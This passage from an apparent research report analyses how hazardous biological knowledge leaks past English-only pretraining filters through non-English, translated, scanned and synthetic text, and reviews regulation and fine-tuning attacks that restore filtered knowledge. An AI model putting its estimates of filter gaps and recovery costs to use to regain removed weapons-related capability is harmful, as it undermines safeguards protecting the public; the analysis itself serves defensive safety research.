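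The 98% recall for English may also be too high. O'Brien and colleagues added web pages to their test documents, but only pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so the test included no web pages that the blocklist misses. If its recall on ordinary English web pages is 90%, the central estimate of the enlargement falls from 3% to 0.6%.

### Asking in the language of the leaked text

For someone who asks in the language of the leaked text, t is close to 1, so N in the worked case rises to 0.02, roughly equal to E. But knowledge from the English residue now has to transfer to that language, so adding N and E in full is right only for a user who asks in both languages and combines the answers. If all the foreign text is in Russian and t is 0.3 in both directions, a Russian question draws on 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.0196, or about 0.026. An English question draws on almost the same amount.

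The English filter also protects against questions asked in Russian. Without it, the text useful for a Russian question would have been 0.02 from Russian and 0.3 × 0.98 from English, or 0.314 in total, so the filter removed about 92% of the useful text. With the central estimates, it removes 93%. But if t is only 0.01, the removed English text would not have helped much with Russian questions, and the filter removes only 69% of a much smaller total.

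### How strong are the arguments on each side?

The gap could matter even though only a small share of hazardous text is in other languages, because a small share of a huge corpus is still a lot of text. A 15-trillion-token corpus would contain an estimated 1.5 billion or so tokens of non-English proxy text, and a filter with an r_N of 40% would miss 900 million of them. Souly and colleagues showed in poisoning experiments that the number of documents can matter more than their share.

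This reply is weaker than it seems, because the same filter would also miss about 3 billion tokens of English proxy text. If t is 0.1, the 900 million non-English tokens are worth only 90 million English ones, so anyone worried about their absolute number should worry far more about the missed English text.

Knowledge transfers only partially between languages, which is a better argument that leakage doesn't materially weaken filtering, at least for users who ask in English. Real web pages that mix languages could weaken this argument by helping a model connect the languages. Gaber and colleagues tested something similar by randomly replacing words in the training text with their dictionary equivalents in the other language. This raised t between English and Arabic only from 0.9% to 2.2%. Training the model to give matching passages similar internal activity raised it to 2.5%.

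Users can choose which language to prompt in, so they might reach hazardous knowledge that the filter missed in other languages. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives this concern some support from unlearning research, describing how removal in one language can leave traces in others. But an English-dominated corpus contains little non-English text for a filtered model to learn from. Switching languages therefore gives a determined user access to a small body of knowledge, but it doesn't restore what the filter removed in English.

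English misses dominate the residue in most of the cases above, so a developer could reasonably fix those first. But an English filter's misses in other languages are systematic, and an average over the whole subject can hide a topic where they are large. The break-even share also applies to single topics, and it is 25% when r_N is 40% and t is 0.1. If 40% of the text on a topic is in Russian, E for that topic is 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 and N is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.024, so the Russian text contributes twice as much as the English text, even to answers in English. There can be a few topics like this even when the overall s is 1%.

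### Does foreign text repeat what English text says?

Much technical writing in other languages covers material that is also available in English. These non-English versions are harmless only if the model could have learned the material anyway. Once a filter has removed nearly all the English versions, a non-English version may be one of the few that remain. The harm from non-English leakage therefore depends on how many English versions got past the filter, not on how many there were originally.

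The table shows how a filter with r_E = 98% and r_N = 40% affects three invented facts, with t = 0.1 in both directions. The last two columns give the effective number of appearances available for answering a question.

| Fact | Appearances before filtering | Appearances after filtering | Asked in English | Asked in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly in English | 990 English, 10 Russian | 19.8 English, 6 Russian | 20.4 | 8.0 |
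| Mostly in Russian | 10 English, 990 Russian | 0.2 English, 594 Russian | 59.6 | 594 |
| Rare and only in Russian | 20 Russian | 12 Russian | 1.2 | 12 |

For the fact that appears mostly in English, the Russian copies hardly matter, because they add only 0.6 of an appearance to the 19.8 English ones that the filter missed. The filter removed about 98% of the knowledge that an English question would have drawn on. For the fact that appears mostly in Russian, it removed only about 45%, because Russian text supplied most of the knowledge even for English questions.

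The rare fact is the hardest case to judge. The table's figure of 1.2 appearances for a question in English is probably too high, since rare facts hardly transferred in the experiment by Oji and colleagues. A question in Russian would draw on all 12 appearances, which may or may not be enough for the model to have learned the fact.

Gaber and colleagues argue that a model that learns the same fact separately in two languages stores it twice. If so, a duplicate in Russian doesn't strengthen the English copy much, but it gives the model a second copy that English filtering doesn't affect. Duplicated foreign text therefore matters little for English questions and more for Russian ones, while unique foreign text can matter for both if there is enough of it.

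No one has measured how much of the hazardous information in non-English text is missing from English text. That share is probably small, because research topics are much the same everywhere, but it is likely concentrated in the local manuals, theses and textbooks that an English blocklist tends to miss.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula treats capability as proportional to the amount of text. If a model learns most from a fact's first appearances, the effect of the foreign text depends on how much English text remains. In the worked case, a fact that appeared 1,000 times before filtering still appears about 20 times in English, and the foreign text adds the equivalent of 6 more appearances. On the steep logarithmic curve used earlier, where 1,000 appearances teach a fact fully, those 6 raise knowledge of the fact from 44% to 47%. If the English filter had been perfect, they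 would have raised it from zero to 28%. If the model instead learned a fact only after 50 appearances, the foreign text would make no difference in either case.

The formula also uses a single value of t for all documents, although t and r_N are probably linked. If the documents that an English blocklist misses are also those whose content transfers worst, N is somewhat smaller than the formula implies.

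Hazardous texts also differ in how useful they are to a model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects text about a subject, while the developer wants to remove text that improves the model's capability. The two overlap, but some influential text may contain none of the knowledge that the classifier detects.

In one version of their Persian corpus, Oji and colleagues removed only the sentences that mentioned both the subject of a fact and the answer, which made up 0.61% of the tokens. The model's accuracy in Persian fell from 46.6% to 40.0%. When they removed every sentence that mentioned the subject, it fell to 32.4%. They suspect that the model had learned the facts from longer passages in which the subject and the answer appeared in different sentences. A count of text that openly states hazardous facts could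 therefore miss some of the text the model learns from.

These errors don't all go in the same direction. A steep learning curve makes the non-English text matter less than N indicates if some English text on the fact remains, and more if none does. The formula is most reliable for comparing filters and corpora, and least reliable for predicting a test score.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published a comparison of two otherwise identical models, one trained with non-English hazardous text and one without it. Blevins and Zettlemoyer suggested a related experiment in 2022, retraining English models on text verified to be entirely English. They also warned that it is nearly impossible to control exactly which languages a model is trained on, because corpora are too large to check by hand.

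The closest evidence comes from Oji and colleagues, although they designed their study to measure transfer from English to Persian. Removing the Persian sentences about their 500 test facts lowered accuracy in Persian by 14.2 percentage points, but accuracy in English only fell from 52.6% to 51.6%. With 500 questions, the sampling error on each English score is about 2 points, so the Persian text may have had no effect on English accuracy. The model trained after random removal scored 54.2% in English, which also suggests that a 1-point difference is noise.

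This result fits the view that non-English text adds little to English answers when English text on the same facts remains. But the researchers left that English text in place, whereas a hazard filter would remove it, and the effect could differ for facts with no English copies. Arabic text had almost no average effect in English on Gaber and colleagues' invented facts, some of which never appeared in English, but those facts lacked the shared terminology of real technical writing.

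A score can also rise without the model learning any hazardous facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on false information about biological threats, and this often raised the proxy score. They suspect that the biology-themed text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. If leaked Russian biology text raised a model's score, a developer would need to check whether the same amount of harmless Russian biology text raised it just as much.

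### Is the weakening material?

The leak probably doesn't change English proxy scores enough to measure. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering lowered the score on the robust version of WMDP-Bio by about 8 points. Under the steep learning curve above, a filter that leaves 2% of the text removes 56% of the knowledge, so a perfect filter would have lowered the score by about 14 points. Increasing the remaining text by 31%, as in the worked case, would then restore about half a point, and increasing it by 3%, as under the central estimates, would restore less than a tenth of a point. Both effects are smaller than the sampling error of 1.7 points.

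Other results from the same study suggest that effects this small would be indistinguishable from ordinary variations. O'Brien and colleagues trained two of their models further on multiple-choice questions, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. The robust score rose by about 2 points for both the filtered and the unfiltered model. Using the classifier throughout training let back in many documents that the blocklist alone would have removed, but it raised the average of the robust and cloze scores by only 0.6 points.

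Testing the model in Russian might produce a different result. This example again uses the central estimates and the steep curve, but assumes that all the foreign text is in Russian. If the filter worked as well in Russian as in English, the model would keep about 17% of the knowledge when asked in Russian. With an r_N of 40%, it would keep about 32%. If ten languages shared the foreign text equally, the rise in each would only be from 16% to 20%. These percentages depend on an invented curve, but they show how a leak that can't be detected in English could still be noticeable in the language of the leaked text.

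The effort needed to restore the capability is harder to estimate. A 3% larger residue should barely change how much English text an attacker needs, since even the biology left in neighbouring subjects made little difference in the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues. However, a model may hold knowledge from Russian text that harmless training could make available in English. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning their filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not raise the proxy scores, but those models had seen almost no non-English text, so they had little such knowledge to bring out. It is still unknown whether harmless training would have this effect on a model trained on a partly multilingual corpus.

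Whether the leak should change a release decision depends on how the developer justifies the release. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can support a safety case (a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable) based on the model's inability to do harm. An argument that a model lacks certain knowledge has to hold in every language the model can use. O'Brien and colleagues also note that where a model can use a search tool, a person could often use it directly, so the model may add little. Most leaked web text is also public, which weakens the case for withholding a model over it. But a model that has learned this text can save users the work of finding, translating and understanding it in a language they can't read.

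A developer with a purely English corpus can probably make the inability argument without measuring anything in other languages. Even with s at 0.5%, r_N at 10% and t at 0.3, the leak enlarges the residue by only about 7%, and the model is unlikely to be fluent enough in most other languages for asking questions in those languages to help. A developer who adds 5% multilingual text can't yet make the argument without such measurements, because the leak could plausibly enlarge the residue by anywhere from almost nothing to about 70%. The developer would have to measure two of the three uncertain inputs, s and r_N, because they depend on the corpus and the filter, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

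## How does the answer change when the corpus is mainly non-English?

An English-only filter protects much less when most of the hazardous text is in another language. For example, if 60% of the hazardous text were in Russian, the filter would remove about two thirds of the text that helps a model answer in English, but only about a sixth of the text that helps it answer in Russian. A good Russian filter would restore most of the protection. However, a corpus can be mostly non-English and still have most of its hazardous text in English, so few developers may face a case this extreme.

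### Which developers have such a corpus?

A developer's country does not reliably indicate the languages in its corpus. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a South Korean company's model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly 70% of which came from Nemotron, a public collection from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. Any hazardous text that NVIDIA left in the collection, in whatever language, also reaches the Korean model unless its developer removes it.

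Other developers start from someone else's finished model. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes further training of existing models for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Burmese. The 150 billion tokens of new data included text in those languages, reasoning problems, code, and passages paired with English translations. If a base model had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens, this would add only 1%. Most of the resulting model's hazardous knowledge would come from the base model's corpus, and filtering the new text can't remove it.

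The new text could, however, undo a filter that the base model's developer had applied. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens in their fine-tuning attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models. A team that continued training a filtered model on 150 billion unfiltered tokens would accidentally give it as much proxy text if 0.2% of those tokens were proxy text. The effect would probably be weaker, because the proxy text would be spread thinly through other material.

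Chinese developers also train on text from many places. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens. It contains more multilingual text than the previous model's corpus, and scientific papers and technical reports were given priority. More technical papers would raise the non-English hazard share (s) only if many of them were not in English.

Figures for whole corpora are scarce. The Swiss model *Apertus* is among the most multilingual, with 1,811 languages and about 40% of its 15 trillion pretraining tokens in languages other than English. The first stage of training used a mixture of 4.8 trillion tokens of English educational text, 3.6 trillion of other languages, and about 0.3 trillion of code and mathematics. So English is the majority language even in a model meant to serve speakers of other languages. The *MrBERT* corpus is two thirds English, and the second-largest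 language, Spanish, makes up under 9%.

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) experimented with smaller shares of English, between 20% and 60%. Even at 20%, English had a much larger share than Spanish, German and French, which had between 5% and 6% each. These examples don't show how common each kind of corpus is.

### When is most of the hazardous text non-English?

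Because scientists publish so much in English, s can be far below the non-English share of the corpus. The table uses the same method as the earlier estimates for English-dominated corpora. It assumes that English makes up half of the web and a fraction p of the relevant technical text.

| Non-English share of corpus | s if p = 90% | s if p = 80% | s if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (as in Apertus) | 7% | 14% | 40% |
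| 60% | 14% | 27% | 60% |
| 80% | 31% | 50% | 80% |
| 95% | 68% | 83% | 95% |

If 90% of the relevant technical text is in English, s reaches 60% only when about 93% of the corpus is in other languages. If hazardous text is spread across languages in the same proportions as other text, a corpus that is 60% non-English is enough for s to reach 60%.

The method assumes the developer takes web pages without favouring technical ones in any language. A developer who wants a model to work well in Japanese has good reason to add Japanese journals, textbooks and theses, which would raise s. Quality filters could also change s. In the 20 largest non-English languages, *Apertus* kept the third of documents its classifiers rated most structured and rich in knowledge, and later only the top tenth. This probably favoured technical writing, but *Apertus* selected its English text for educational value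 too, so the net effect on s is unclear.

For a corpus like this one, s could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 40%, compared with a central estimate of 3% for a corpus with 5% multilingual text. That difference alone is enough to change the answer. If an English blocklist catches 98% of English hazardous text and 40% of the rest, and transfer efficiency (t) is 0.1, the other languages would increase the English residue by about a fifth when s is 7% and would triple it when s is 40%.

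### The calculation with a high share

In the worked case for an English-dominated corpus, the filter catches 98% of English hazardous text and none of the rest, and t is 0.3. If those values stay the same but 60% of the hazardous text is in Russian and the rest is in English, the English text that gets past the filter is 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 of all the hazardous text. The Russian text, all of which gets past, is worth 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to someone asking in English, about 22 times as much.

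Before filtering, the effective hazardous text available for an English question is 0.4 + 0.18 = 0.58. After filtering, it is 0.188, so the filter removes about 68%, compared with over 97% in the original case. If t were 1, the filter would remove only about 39%, and the same is true for a user who asks in both languages and combines the answers.

Someone who asks only in Russian gets even more from the filtered model. Before filtering, they could draw on 0.6 from Russian text and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 from English text, for a total of 0.72. The filter removes nearly all of the English contribution and none of the Russian, which leaves 0.602, a reduction of about 16%.

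Better recall in Russian (r_N) quickly restores the protection, as the table shows. Recall in English stays at 98%, and t stays at 0.3 except in the last column, which counts all the text in full.

| Recall in Russian | Removed, asked in English | Removed, asked in Russian | Removed, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 16% | 39% |
| 40% | 80% | 50% | 63% |
| 80% | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| 90% | 96% | 91% | 93% |
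| 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

An English blocklist might produce the result in the second row by accident. A developer who then tested the model only in English could report that the filter had removed four fifths of the useful text, even though half of the text a Russian speaker could use would remain.

These percentages are shares of text, and knowledge may fall much less. Suppose a fact appears 400 times in English and 600 times in Russian, and the model learns it along the steep curve used earlier, where the first few appearances teach the most. With the English-only filter, the model keeps about 97% of what it would have known when asked in Russian. It keeps 63% if the filter also catches 90% of the Russian text, and 42% if it catches 98%. The curve is invented, but if the true one is similar, a moderately good Russian filter would leave much of the knowledge in place.

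The missed text also covers the subject more completely than it would in a mainly English corpus. When Russian is the main language, the corpus is likely to contain introductory textbooks, laboratory manuals and research papers on the same topic, and the filter misses them all.

### Building a filter for the main language

Unlike the developer of an English model, a developer who wants a Russian model can't discard Russian text, so the hazard filter has to work in Russian.

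A developer whose corpus is mainly Russian is well placed to build a Russian filter, since it employs native speakers and presumably has a language model that reads Russian. It could use O'Brien and colleagues' method to build a blocklist from Russian papers. Translating the English list would be quicker but would miss terms that only Russian scientists use.

A plain text search also works less well in some languages. Russian nouns change endings with their role in the sentence, so a search for the dictionary form misses many uses. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a search for a short term can match parts of two unrelated words. Native speakers would notice such problems quickly, but they would still need labelled Russian documents to measure the filter's recall, and the WMDP papers that define proxy knowledge are mostly in English.

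A developer that concentrates on its own language could neglect English. Suppose the filter catches 98% of the Russian hazardous text and none of the English. It removes about 82% of the text useful for answering a question in Russian, but only 30% for one in English. The simplest remedy is to run an English filter as well, since published methods already work in English.

Filtering is harder when the corpus has no single main language. If all the non-English hazardous text is in one language, a filter with 88% recall in that language is enough to remove 95% of the effective hazardous text for English questions. If that text is split equally among ten languages, the developer needs filters with 98% recall in nine of them to reach the same 95%.

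Real corpora are less even than that. In the *MrBERT* corpus, five languages (Spanish, German, French, Russian and Hungarian) make up about 65% of the non-English text, excluding code and mathematics. In the most multilingual mixture from *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Spanish, German and French together make up only about a fifth of the non-English text. A developer with a corpus like the second would probably do better with one multilingual classifier than with a separate filter for each language.

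### What multilingual developers filter now

The *Apertus* team gives one of the fullest accounts of filtering a multilingual corpus. It removed text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, replaced email addresses and other personal details with markers, and filtered out toxic text. None of these steps targets hazardous technical knowledge. The toxicity labels cover violence, abuse, and bias based on race, gender, religion or ability, so a neutrally worded virology paper would pass this filter.

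A hazard filter could still use the same structure as the toxicity filter, which covers nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. A multilingual encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, first turns each document into a list of numbers that represent its content. A small classifier for each language then uses those numbers to estimate whether the document is toxic. With this structure, a developer would need only a small classifier and some labelled documents for each new language.

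Two of the team's choices would work poorly in a hazard filter. The team removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language, regardless of how much toxic text the language contained. A hazard filter that removed a fixed 1% could catch at most a third of the hazardous text in a language where such text made up 3%. The team also exempted its English educational collections from the toxicity filter because a classifier had already selected them for quality. This exemption is reasonable when filtering insults, but hazardous technical knowledge is most likely to appear in educational text.

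The team did not apply quality or toxicity filters to languages outside the 20 largest non-English ones, because those languages had too little text to spare. The unfiltered languages probably contain little hazardous text of their own, though mislabeled English pages can end up in their data.

The team also published the scripts that build the corpus, so outsiders could rebuild it, run a hazard filter on each language, and measure s and r_N. They can't do this for most large models.

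### China's rules on training data

Chinese regulators already expect developers to filter each language separately, though for content other than hazardous knowledge. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), in effect since 1 November 2025, requires providers of AI services to assess the data in each language they use and to build separate keyword lists and classifiers for each language. A provider without these fails the assessment. The specification also recommends, but does not require, adapting the filters to each language's grammar and context.

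The filters have to remove "illegal and unhealthy" information. This term covers 29 of the 31 risks listed in a companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The 29 include subversion, separatism, pornography, discrimination, and violations of copyright and privacy, but hazardous technical knowledge is not listed among them. The closest entries are endangering national security, promoting terrorism, and a general entry for other content that the law prohibits. A regulator could interpret these to cover weapons instructions, but keywords for terrorist propaganda would not find a paper on growing a virus.

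The standards also require the provider to check a random sample from each source, such as a website or a dataset, before collecting text from it. The provider may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. After filtering, people must check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software must check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must be clean.

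These limits measure how clean the remaining data is, not recall. If 1% of a corpus were hazardous, a filter that removed nothing would leave it 99% clean and pass both checks. The checks can also miss bad data concentrated in one language. If a language makes up 1% of the text, a random sample of 4,000 items contains about 40 in that language. The limit allows 160 bad items, so all 40 could be bad without the corpus failing. A provider that extended these checks to hazardous knowledge would need much stricter limits and a separate sample for each language.

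Both standards require providers who use foreign data to combine it with a reasonable proportion of domestic data, but neither specifies the proportion. "Foreign" here means from outside mainland China, so it includes Chinese-language pages from Taiwan but not English-language journals from Beijing. The rule therefore doesn't determine how much of a provider's corpus is in Chinese.

The model developers Alibaba and Baidu helped draft both standards, and DeepSeek helped draft the one on services. It is less certain how strictly the authorities apply them. The Georgetown University centre that translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's service standard doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese developers compete so fiercely.

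A later, non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, does address hazardous knowledge. Two bodies under China's internet regulator released it in September 2025, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses it. The framework's drafters warn that developers could lose control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and recommend that developers exclude sensitive data in these fields from training. In a passage that the state newspaper China Daily quotes, they acknowledge that broad training datasets may include basic knowledge about such weapons.

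The recommendation could become a rule fairly quickly. Sheehan and Singer point out that the standards body published a draft plan for technical standards four months after the first version of the framework. Ten days after the second version, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. If the body also turned the advice on weapons data into a standard, Chinese developers could reuse the system of keyword lists and classifiers they already need in each language, though they would have to write new lists and train the classifiers on new examples.

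### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can show this in another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them were due to start a year later.

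The code's safety chapter lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a suitable safety measure, though its illustration concerns text that could teach a model bad tendencies rather than hazardous facts. Developers who sign the code must choose measures that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. This favours pretraining filters for open-weight models, because they have held up better against fine-tuning than other defences. The measure doesn't mention languages, but a developer would struggle to show that an English-only filter was adequate for a model that also answers in Polish.

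Many national-language models may fall outside the safety chapter, which applies only to models that pose a "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The Commission can also designate smaller models, but the developer of a model below the threshold has no automatic duty to assess the model's knowledge of weapons.

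### Why open weights raise the stakes

Much of the protection that Chinese rules require is in the service around the model. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's service standard, providers must use keywords and classifiers to detect illegal requests, suspend users who persist, and employ people to monitor the system. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the model privately avoids all these safeguards, but their copy was still trained without the material the developer removed.

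The Chinese framework describes part of this problem. According to Sheehan and Singer, it warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that flaws in a base model can spread to everything built on it. Its only remedy is stronger assessment of such flaws, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

Hazardous knowledge could spread in the same way. If a developer releases a model with unfiltered knowledge from Russian text, another team may continue training it for Kazakh or Uzbek without testing it in Russian. *SEA-LION-v4.8* describes training on passages paired with translations to help a model connect its languages, which might also make the knowledge easier to use in a new language. Experiments so far suggest that such paired text mainly improves translation, and nobody seems to have tested its effect on hazardous knowledge.

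Testing in every major language of the corpus, including English, is most valuable before release because a developer can't withdraw published weights.

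## Does closing this gap deserve priority over other ways hazardous knowledge gets through?

For a developer of a mainly English model, text in other languages is rarely the main way hazardous knowledge gets past filtering, but it is one of the cheapest to address. A basic fix is worth making early, as long as it doesn't take much money or staff away from fixing larger gaps. If much of the hazardous text is in other languages, that fix should come first.

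### Comparing fixes by what they cost

A large leak can be a poor target if closing it is very expensive or removes a great deal of harmless text. A developer can rank possible fixes by

priority = usable hazardous knowledge removed / (money spent + value of harmless text lost).

How usable a leaked document is depends on whether the person asking will also ask in its language.

In the central estimates for a corpus with 5% multilingual text, about 1% of the hazardous text is not in English, and an English blocklist misses 60% of that and 2% of the English hazardous text. The table compares two possible improvements, measured as shares of all the hazardous text in the corpus before filtering.

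| Improvement | Part of corpus to screen | Removed, as usable in English | Removed, as usable by someone who asks in every language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the English misses | 95% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| Raise recall on other languages from 40% to 90% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

If cost is proportional to the amount of text screened, the two improvements are about equally cost-effective against English questions, but the foreign-language fix is about ten times as cost-effective against someone who asks in every language and combines the answers. That assumption understates the cost of the foreign-language fix, however, because labelled examples and native-speaking reviewers don't get much cheaper when a language makes up less of the corpus.

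### How large are the other leaks?

Hazardous English documents that the filter misses are the largest leak with a measured size. If recall on ordinary English web pages is 90% rather than 98%, this leak is 9.9% of the hazardous text, while the non-English leak is only 0.6%. A developer could reduce the English leak by removing every document with at least one blocklisted term, instead of at least two. If the terms occur at random, as in the earlier estimate of recall, this would raise recall from 98% to about 99.7%, but it would also discard far more harmless text.

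Hazardous passages inside harmless documents may be an even larger leak. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, most documents with some medical text got past the document filter. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the comparison between document and token filtering with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. At the largest size, token filtering raised the model's error on medical questions by more than twice as much as document filtering did (3.04 against 1.27 on their scale), but it also raised error on biology questions by more than twice as much. Undoing token filtering took 2.16 times as much medical text, a smaller advantage than the nearly ninefold one Rathi and Radford reported. Medicine appears in far more web pages than virology does, so these figures probably overstate the leak for a narrow hazardous subject.

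Late-stage training data is a small but rich target for filtering. The final phase in *Deep Ignorance* drew heavily on academic sources but had under a tenth of the tokens, so thorough checks on it take about a tenth of the resources needed for the whole corpus. If hazardous knowledge weakens during later training, as Souly and colleagues' planted triggers did, then what a model learns late also has less time to fade. O'Brien and colleagues list versions of their model with strong filtering in one phase and weak filtering in the other, as well as copies saved before the final phase, so it should be possible to measure how much each phase contributes.

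None of the filtering experiments discussed so far measures leakage through code, images or scanned pages. Code probably matters more for cyberattacks than for biology. A text filter can check a scanned page only after a program has converted it to text, and a single misread letter in a technical name can make an exact search miss it. Some of the PDF files in Common Crawl are presumably scans, so scanned pages could leak more hazardous knowledge than non-English text does. The two sources also overlap, since older theses and manuals in every language often exist only as scans.

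Leakage through synthetic data, meaning text that a language model wrote, has not been measured either. A model trained without a hazard filter could state hazardous facts in clear, well-organised prose. An English filter should catch such prose about as well as any other English text, so the main danger is that a developer exempts synthetic data from filtering because it looks clean.

Machine translation can carry hazardous English text into the non-English part of a corpus. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of English web text into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens of training data. They selected the English text for quality, not by subject. If 1% of it were proxy text, the translations would contain about 48 billion tokens of proxy text, 32 times the earlier central estimate for all non-English proxy text in a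 15-trillion-token corpus. A developer can prevent this with little compute by running an English hazard filter on the source text and dropping the translations of whatever it removes.

Translation can also bring hazardous text from other languages into English training data. Hugging Face translated web text from more than 500 languages into English to make FineTranslations, a collection of over a trillion tokens, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026). In Hugging Face's tests, models trained on the English side did about as well as models trained on ordinary English web text, so developers have a reason to use it. But a hazardous Russian page in the collection would also exist in English, and a model trained on the translation would not have to transfer the knowledge between languages, so the English side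 needs the same filter as any other English text.

Finally, a model may work out some of the removed knowledge from the science left in its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of this. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids as an ordinary language model learns from words. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins (confidence interval 13% to 60%) and 99% as much on other proteins. So the filtered models learned perhaps a third of what they could have learned about viruses, using only the permitted data.

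Text models show a similar pattern. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that filtering hurt the larger models more on the removed subjects, compared with unfiltered models of the same size. They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning general features of language, which a filter can't remove, while a larger one gains more from text about the subject itself. Models can therefore still infer some hazardous knowledge from permitted science, but preventing this is a poor priority because it would mean removing large parts of ordinary biology.

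### Retrieval and fine-tuning

Hazardous knowledge could still get through by two routes even if a filter caught every hazardous document in every language. One is retrieval, where a model with a search tool can use a document that wasn't in its training data, as O'Brien and colleagues' test with abstracts in the prompt suggests. A company that hosts its own model can at least screen the search results and the answers.

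The other route is fine-tuning, and the protein study gives the most discouraging result so far. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, all with the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at four levels of filtering. The strictest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries. Filtering worked at first. In the largest model, removing all viral proteins lowered the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124 (1 is perfect agreement), and performance on other proteins hardly changed.

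Further training on the removed families then restored the lost performance at every model size. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a high-end graphics processor, and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, and the 3-billion-parameter model needed three to six times as much computation as the 650-million-parameter one. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

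The study has several limits. The researchers trained each model only once, used a single design that is relatively weak on viral proteins, and trained for fewer steps than ESM-2's developers had. They measured prediction, not the ability to cause harm. The price leaves out finding and preparing the data. This matters little for proteins, since public databases hold most of the relevant sequences, but a great deal for text, where no comparable collection of hazardous documents exists. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing, though those runs did not bring full recovery.

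Glarou and Jaggi tested a defence that makes fine-tuning harder, using medicine as a harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge. They trained four models, with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, on educational web pages. They first ranked the pages by medical content with a classifier and removed the highest-ranked ones, which held a fifth of the tokens. While training on the remaining pages, they regularly inserted a step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed pages. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed in fine-tuning before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

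| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

The improvement grew with model size and general ability fell only slightly, but the absolute numbers are small. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens, and every model eventually caught up with the unfiltered one. On medical questions, as opposed to medical papers, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of fine-tuning. The researchers pretrained each model once and did not test hazardous subjects. They also used a weaker suppression setting at the largest size, so the four ratios are not strictly comparable.

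Suppression might do little about non-English text. Glarou and Jaggi point out that a document the classifier misses isn't in the set used for suppression, so the method can counteract it only if the effect spreads beyond that set. Suppressing virology knowledge in English may not suppress it in Russian, since facts transfer poorly between languages. No one seems to have tested this.

Retrieval and fine-tuning limit what a better filter can achieve. Closing the non-English gap would mainly hinder people who only type questions into a model. Someone who can fine-tune the model needs hazardous text to train on, but the documents a developer filtered out are still available to anyone who can find them.

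### What would it cost to close the gap?

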